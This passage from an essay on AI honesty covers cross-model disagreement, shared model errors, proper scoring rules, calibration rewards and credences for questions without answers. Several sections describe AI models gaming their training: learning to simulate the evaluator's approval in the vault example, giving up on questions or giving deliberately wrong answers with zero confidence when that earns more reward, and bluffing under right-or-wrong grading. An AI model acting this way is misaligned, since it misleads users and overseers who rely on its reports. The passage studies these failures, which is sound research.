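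Both helped in some tests. Only combinations of the second kind of unsupervised probe produced labels that didn't follow political leaning more than factual correctness. But no remedy worked reliably across the tests, and none fixed the overconfidence about politics. Canavan and colleagues didn't test peer prediction or methods that retrain the whole model, which might do better.

### When another model is surprised

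Disagreement between models can also serve as a warning. In an example from Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, a Llama model says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A second model, the verifier, reads this answer and assigns the date a low probability. The year was 1941. The researchers measure the verifier's surprise at an answer of T tokens (words or pieces of words) as

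surprise = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens))

The surprise is 2 if the verifier gives every token a probability of one half, and 100 if it gives every token a probability of one hundredth. Calculating it doesn't require any training or knowing the answer.

On a broad multiple-choice test, this measure picked out wrong answers with a score of 0.73, where guessing scores 0.5. The first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. A model that is confidently wrong shows no uncertainty, so the verifier helps most in those cases. On school mathematics the gain was smaller, 0.62 against 0.58. Having the verifier solve each problem and comparing the two answers scored 0.90 there, but took much more computation.

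The signal disappears when the verifier makes the same mistake. For one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy on trivia questions, the verifier's surprise scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85.

### Why agreement is only sometimes evidence

Checking for consistency can expose random errors, because there are many ways to be wrong and random errors rarely fit together. It doesn't help against an error that affects everything in the same way. For example, a historian who misremembers dates at random will eventually date a son's birth before his father's, but if all her dates are exactly ten years late, she will never contradict herself in this way.

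The same is true of agreement between models. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on a wrong one 3% of the time, so about 94% of their shared answers are correct. Suppose instead that they fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong option in 87% of those. Then they agree on the right answer 70% of the time and on a wrong one about 26% of the time, so only 73% of their shared answers are correct, barely more than the 70% each model gets right alone.

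*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model (90.5%), although on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. Models share mistakes in other subjects too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in one large collection of test results, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time, and more accurate models did so more often.

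Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, put the point in a formula. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

With error rates of 10% each, that is 1% if the errors are independent and 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5.

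The exact share of two models' agreed claims that are false can't be calculated without knowing which claims are false, but contradictions again give a minimum. If both models accept the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 and also the claim that it is larger, they share an error. On three of the sets of claims tested, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models agreed on was false, but the minimum from contradictions was only 2% to 11%.

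The rest can't be found this way. If both models wrongly accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are consistent and match those of two models that are right about a pair of claims in which "larger" is true. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no count of unlabeled verdicts can distinguish the two cases without a further assumption about which claims are true.

Choosing models from different developers did little to make their errors more independent. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This may be because models from different companies still learn from much of the same text.

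So agreement and consistency are good evidence of truth when wrong answers are less consistent with one another than correct ones. This is plausible for arithmetic, where everyone who uses a correct method gets the same number and slips produce different ones. It is much less plausible where the same source misleads everyone, such as a tampered camera, a popular textbook or a human weakness in judging indirect evidence.

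### From known answers to unknown ones

All of these experiments use questions whose answers the researchers know, because they couldn't measure accuracy otherwise. Hiding the answers from a method is a fair test of whether it needs them. It is a weaker test of how well the method would work on questions that nobody can check, because those may be harder, human opinion about them may be more uniform, and nobody will have published corrections of the common mistakes.

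Canavan and colleagues also used the answer key in two small ways that developers couldn't repeat. They used it to decide which end of a probe's scale meant "true", as Burns and colleagues had done. They also used it to choose the layer at which they read the models' activity, picking the one where contrast-consistent search worked best on the original mathematics problems.

A method's failures on checkable questions are better evidence of how it will do on uncheckable ones than its successes are. If a professor's opinion can pull a method away from the right answer to a school mathematics problem, it would be odd to trust that method where experts' opinions are all anyone has. A success suggests only that the method works on questions similar to those in the test, and even other checkable questions may not be similar enough. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find errors that two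 models share, and it scored 0.82 on data like its training data but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new kinds of data.

The test with blog authors narrowed the gap, because the researchers had the answers but the human labelers mostly couldn't work them out. Each such success would make it more reasonable to trust a method on questions of the same kind that will stay unanswered, provided the model has evidence about them.

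Coherent labels and agreement between models can't supply missing evidence, so a good method should leave the model uncertain about a question like Socrates's sneeze. The test with political claims comes closest to checking this, and every method that lacked an answer key for the task failed it.

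## Rewarding true answers or well-supported credences

A model with no evidence about Socrates's sneeze should say it doesn't know. But most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing.

### How right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 600 of 1,000 four-option questions without guessing. On the other 400, the first model outputs "I don't know" and the second picks an option at random. The first scores 600. The second gets about 100 more right and scores about 700, but it also gives about 300 false answers.

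Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes, when answers are graded only as right or wrong and "I don't know" gets no credit. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks (standard tests for language models) they examined grade answers this way. Developers use benchmark scores to decide which models and training methods to keep, so Kalai and colleagues think this grading encourages models to bluff, much as exams encourage students to.

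A later version of this work in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini was more accurate, answering 20.6% of the questions correctly against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would average −0.56 and GPT-5-mini −0.05.

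The size of the penalty determines when guessing is worthwhile. If a wrong answer costs L points, and the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, then answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

while abstaining earns nothing. Answering is better only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of 3 points the threshold is 75%, and with 9 points it is 90%.

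Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question, so that a model can adjust to it. The Nature article reports a test of this idea on GPT-5 and three other models. The researchers had each model answer every question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the questions explained how errors and abstentions would be scored, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty for an error. Even with these instructions, all four models scored below zero without the method when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

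An abstention shows only that the model's confidence is below the threshold. To find out how confident the model is, a developer has to ask it for a probability and score that.

### Scoring a stated probability

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Let q be the credence that a model reports in some claim, and let a be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. There are two common ways to penalize the report:

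- The Brier penalty, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is (q − a)².
- The logarithmic penalty is −log q if the claim is true, and −log(1 − q) if it is false.

Under the Brier rule, a report of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalties are about 0.11 and 2.30. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as a model approaches certainty in a false claim.

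Both are proper scoring rules, so a model gets its best expected score by reporting its real credence. To prove this for the Brier rule, let p be that credence.

1. With probability p the claim is true, and the penalty is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it is false, and the penalty is q².
2. The expected penalty is therefore p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².
3. Multiplying this out gives q² − 2pq + p, which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p).
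4. The report q appears only in (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

A model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its actual credence. If its credence is 0.7 and it reports 1, its expected penalty rises by 0.3², or 0.09.

Some sensible-looking rules don't have this property. If the penalty were the distance between q and a, a model with a credence of 0.7 would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting that credence and 0.30 for claiming to be certain, so training with that rule would teach models to exaggerate their certainty.

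### When nobody has the answer

To calculate either penalty, somebody has to know whether the claim is true. For the questions that matter most here, nobody does.

In the vault example, suppose the evaluator has watched the footage and has a credence of 0.9 that the diamond is on the pedestal. The model has noticed signs of tampering and has a credence of 0.2. Nobody can go in and look, so the developers can't calculate the real penalty. They might instead average the two possible penalties, using the evaluator's credence as the probability that the diamond is there. By the formula in the proof, the penalty for reporting q is then (q − 0.9)² + 0.09. If the developers could use the truth, the model would expect a penalty of (q − 0.2)² + 0.16.

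| The model's report | Penalty averaged over the evaluator's credence | Penalty the model would expect if the truth were used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

A model scored by the evaluator's credence does best by reporting 0.9, which it doesn't believe. The Brier rule is working normally, because in the proof the best report is whatever probability is used to take the average, and here that probability is the evaluator's. Another proper rule wouldn't help. The logarithmic penalty, averaged in the same way, is also lower for reporting 0.9 (about 0.33) than for reporting 0.2 (about 1.47).

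Scoring the model against the evaluator's verdict is slightly worse than scoring it against her credence. If she marks the claim "true", the penalty for reporting q is (q − 1)², so the best report is 1, which is more confident than she is. A model trained this way learns to report the probability that she will say "true", so it simulates the evaluator. Peer prediction uses other models' answers instead of her credence, but those models may share her mistake.

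But developers don't need the answer in every case. The owners could open the vault after one night in 100, chosen at random, and score only the reports from those nights. The model's expected penalty for any report would then be a hundredth of what it would otherwise be, so the honest report would still have the lowest. This works only if the model can't predict which nights the owners will choose.

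The choice also has to be random. Suppose that the owners simply wait for the truth to come out, and that it does so in half of the cases where the diamond is there but in only a tenth of those where it is gone, because thieves cover their tracks. A model with a credence of 0.2 then gets the best expected score by reporting

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.56

Scoring only the cases that come to light would teach the model to underestimate thefts. This method could not score answers about Socrates's sneeze at all, because there is nothing to check them against.

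### Accuracy and fit with the evidence

If developers can't score a credence against the truth, they might instead ask whether the evidence supports it. Philosophers disagree about which of these standards is more basic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* defines veritism as the view that accuracy is the only thing about beliefs that is valuable for its own sake. Accuracy-first epistemology, which James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew helped develop, tries to derive the rules of rational belief from the goal of accuracy. Evidentialists such as Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold that what a person should believe depends only on her evidence.

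Joyce's main argument is about credences that break the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of someone who is more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five. Suppose his credences are 0.6 and 0.4. If both claims are true, or both false, his Brier penalties add up to 0.52. If she wrote exactly six, they add up to 0.72. If he had given both claims a credence of 0.5, the total would have been 0.50 in every case. He can therefore know, without learning anything about Eliot, that other credences would be more accurate than his. Joyce showed that all such credences have this defect, given suitable measures of accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, philosophers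 now most commonly use strictly proper scoring rules as these measures.

The report that best fits the model's evidence also has the best expected accuracy, judged by that evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 that the diamond is there. In 100 cases like this one, the diamond should be there in about 20. Reporting 0.2 every time would result in a total penalty of about 16 points, compared with about 65 for reporting 0.9.

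The two standards can disagree about a single case. If the signs of tampering were a false alarm and the diamond is still there, a report of 0.2 receives a penalty of 0.64 and a report of 0.9 receives only 0.01. The careless report of 0.9 was more accurate, but an evidentialist will say that 0.2 was the right credence given the evidence. This disagreement does little harm in training, because such luck averages out over many examples.

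Evidence that misleads in the same way every time is a bigger problem. Suppose the vault's tamper alarm has passed every test, but nobody has tested it in damp weather, when it goes off without any tampering. After an alarm on a damp night, the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 that the diamond is there, but it is there on 90% of such nights. The average penalty would then be 0.58 for reporting 0.2 and only 0.09 for reporting 0.9.

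If the owners open the vault after some of these alarms, they gain new evidence, which soon supports a credence of 0.9. As long as answers keep arriving, the two standards lead to the same credence. If nobody ever opens the vault, the evidence continues to support 0.2, and an evidentialist does not fault a model that keeps reporting it. Someone who cares only about accuracy can say that the model may be badly wrong, but can't say what it should report instead.

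Accuracy can also seem to justify believing something for the wrong reasons. Suppose the owners give extra sensors only to models that share their confidence. A model that raised its credence to 0.9 would expect to lose 0.49 on this question, but if the sensors reduced its expected penalty by 0.1 on each of ten later questions, it would gain 1.0. Total accuracy therefore favors the unsupported credence. Some philosophers who put accuracy first answer that we should judge a credence only by how well it matches its own claim, not by its effects on other beliefs. Training that adds up a model's scores over a long task would count those effects.

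An evidentialist has to say whose evidence counts. The evaluator's evidence supports a credence of 0.9, and the model's supports 0.2. Scoring reports by their fit with the evaluator's evidence reproduces the first column of the table. Developers would rather score them by their fit with the model's evidence, but then they have to know what the model has detected and how strongly it bears on the question about the diamond, which is the information they wanted the reporter to provide.

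They could also aim for the credence that everyone's combined evidence supports. Suppose a guard phones the evaluator to say he can see the diamond, and that such a call is eight times as likely if the diamond is there as if it isn't. The model doesn't know about the call. Its credence of 0.2 amounts to odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by eight gives odds of 2 to 1, or a credence of about 0.67. (This assumes that whatever misled the model wouldn't also affect the guard.) Neither the evaluator nor the model would have given this answer alone.

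Anti-realists can accept fit with the evidence as a standard for uncheckable questions, which is an advantage over rewarding truth. A strict anti-realist who doubts that there is a fact about Socrates's sneeze can't make sense of a penalty that depends on it. But she can agree that people rarely sneeze in their sleep, so a credence of 0.9 would be absurd. Realists and anti-realists could therefore train a model to give the same low credence.

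### Training models to state their confidence

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Kalai and colleagues point out that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after it learned to predict text, but became less so after reinforcement learning.

Calibration alone is a weak standard. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. As the Nature article notes, a model that always answers wrongly and always states zero confidence is also perfectly calibrated.

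Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore reward accuracy and calibration together. Their model gives an answer and its confidence q that the answer is correct. It earns a point if the answer is correct, minus the Brier penalty on its confidence:

- A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)².
- A wrong answer earns −q².

If the answer has probability p of being correct and the model honestly reports p as its confidence, the model's expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer it considers most likely and stating its real confidence.

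The point for correctness is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that is 60% sure of its answer and says so would expect to lose 0.24 points, but it could lose nothing by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The point isn't enough if the penalty is logarithmic, because the honest answer would then earn an expected 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 points or so, still less than the zero points for a deliberate mistake.

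Damani and colleagues worked out this danger in theory. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that it also arises in practice. Their models learned to give up on some questions when doing so earned more reward. Training with rewards that lacked this flaw was less prone to the problem.

Tan and colleagues also show that the calibration reward is closely related to Kalai's thresholds. It equals the model's average score when a threshold t is drawn at random with density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more likely than high ones. If the model's stated confidence is above t, it has to answer, earning 1 point if it is right and losing t/(1 − t) if it is wrong. Otherwise it abstains and earns nothing. A stated confidence of 0.7 earns an average of 0.91 points for a correct answer and −0.49 for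 a wrong one, exactly as under Damani's reward. Other threshold distributions produce other proper rewards. Some of these punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, which a developer might want for medical questions.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have too little information. They tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar datasets, including trivia, mathematics and science. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and calculated the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

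| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond predicting text | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
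| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On similar questions, the calibration reward almost eliminated the error with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar ones, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse than it had been before training, while the calibration reward roughly halved the original error, to 0.21. That is still large. It could mean, for example, that a model is right 60% of the time when it claims 81% confidence. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

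The pattern was similar after training on mathematics. Calibration error on mathematics problems was 0.10, compared with 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward. On unfamiliar subjects, it was 0.25 compared with 0.49.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to think about its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its error on similar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip that step.

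Newer work builds on this approach. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the method from one answer to several possible answers, each with a probability. *SanSi* (2026) describes a reward that penalizes confidence by subtracting the stated probability from the score. On new questions close to the training data, training with this reward gave a calibration error of 0.129, compared with 0.149 for training directly on the correct answers.

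All these methods need an answer key in both training and testing, even for the "unfamiliar" questions. Among the questions to which a model assigns 80% confidence, it could be right on 80% of the checkable ones and only half of the uncheckable ones, and nobody would notice. Since calibration already gets noticeably worse between HotpotQA and trivia, developers shouldn't assume that it will hold for questions about tampered cameras. An evaluator simulator could also pass the tests. Where the answer key matches what the evaluator would say, the simulator's confidence that she will approve an answer is as well calibrated as an honest model's confidence that the answer is true.

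### What to report when there is no answer

For a realist, there is a fact about whether Socrates sneezed, even if no one can check it, so a credence about it can be more or less accurate. If there is no fact about whether Tom is bald, it's unclear how to score a credence that he is.

One proposal is a credence of 0.5. *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (2017) discusses the philosopher Nicholas Smith's view that truth comes in degrees and that a credence should equal the degree of truth one expects. On this view, if "Tom is bald" is half true, someone who knows exactly how much hair Tom has should have a credence of 0.5 in that sentence. But 0.5 is also the right credence that a fair coin has landed heads when the result is out of sight, so a user who sees "0.5" can't tell whether to look for the answer. The test in which Canavan and colleagues set a target of 0.5 for political claims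 has the same limitation.

A model could also abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that some real-world questions are unanswerable however capable the model is, and that declining to answer them avoids errors. "I don't know" is a good reply to the question about the sneeze, but it is misleading in Tom's case because it implies that there is something to know.

The philosopher Hartry Field proposed a way for credences to distinguish the two cases. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), he argued that a person's credences in a claim and its negation may add up to less than 1, and that the shortfall measures how strongly she believes there is no fact of the matter. Both credences can be calculated from ordinary probabilities that the claim is determinately true, determinately false, or neither. The credence in the claim is the first probability,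 and the credence in its negation is the second. If Tom is clearly a borderline case of baldness, the credences that he is bald and that he is not bald are both 0. "Tom is either bald or not bald" still has a credence of 1, because Field keeps classical logic.

Field wanted to preserve the distinction between facts that nobody can verify and cases where there is no fact. He used events deep inside a black hole as an example of unverifiable facts. If the laws of physics involve chance, nobody outside can predict these events, and anyone who fell in would die before reaching them. Credences in a claim about them and in its negation should still add up to 1. He found it "beyond belief" that cases like Tom's could also involve unverifiable facts, as epistemicists think.

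The difference can affect what people do. A mathematician whose credences in the continuum hypothesis and its negation add up to 1 will look for evidence about which is true. A mathematician whose credences add up to much less than 1 will think that search is misguided, and may develop set theory both with the hypothesis and with its negation.

Joyce's argument seems to count against Field. Credences of 0 in "Tom is bald" and 0 in "Tom is not bald" have a total Brier penalty of 1 whether or not Tom is bald. Credences of 0.5 in each would have a penalty of 0.5 either way. Since Field accepts that Tom is either bald or not, he appears to have chosen credences that are certain to be less accurate. He could reply that accuracy should mean closeness to what is *determinately* true. In a borderline case neither claim is determinately true, so credences of 0 in both would be perfectly accurate.

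That reply shows that the Brier rule can't settle the dispute, because somebody first has to decide what a borderline claim counts as. Imagine a model that gives a 30% probability that the answer to some question is yes, 10% that it is no, and 60% that the question has no answer. The best report under the Brier rule is always the average value of a, so it depends on the grader's policy:

| What the grader does if there is no answer | Best credence in "yes" | Best credence in "no" | Sum |
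|---|---|---|---|
| Counts both claims as untrue (a = 0) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Counts both as half true (a = 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Cancels the question | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

The first policy produces Field's credences and the second produces Smith's. The third treats the credence like a bet that is called off if there is no winner. Each policy gives the model a reason to report honestly, but a reader can tell only from Field's credences that the question probably has no answer. The reader can also divide 0.30 by 0.40 to get 0.75, the probability of "yes" if there is an answer.

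Betting raises a difficulty for anyone who allows more confidence than Field does. *Indeterminacy and Triviality* considers a person who is fully confident that Frida is tall, and so should be willing to bet everything on it, but who is less than fully confident that this is determinately true. Full confidence in a claim seems like it should bring full confidence that the claim is determinately true. Field's credences satisfy this principle, because on his account a claim always gets the same credence as the claim that it is determinately true. But the paper argues that the principle leads to a puzzle when combined with a few modest assumptions, so its appeal isn't a decisive point in Field's favor.

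Reports to users would be clearer if the model were asked for two numbers: the probability that the question has an answer, and its credence in "yes" if it does. The model in the example would report 0.40 and 0.75. A realist would want the first number close to 1 and the second very low for Socrates's sneeze. A supervaluationist would want the first number close to 0 for Tom's baldness.

Developers can train the second number only on questions whose answers they know. To train the first, they must be able to sort questions into those with answers and those without, and they could start with cases that hardly anyone disputes. In Tom's case, they would have to take a side, because an epistemicist would consider a first number close to 0 a mistake.
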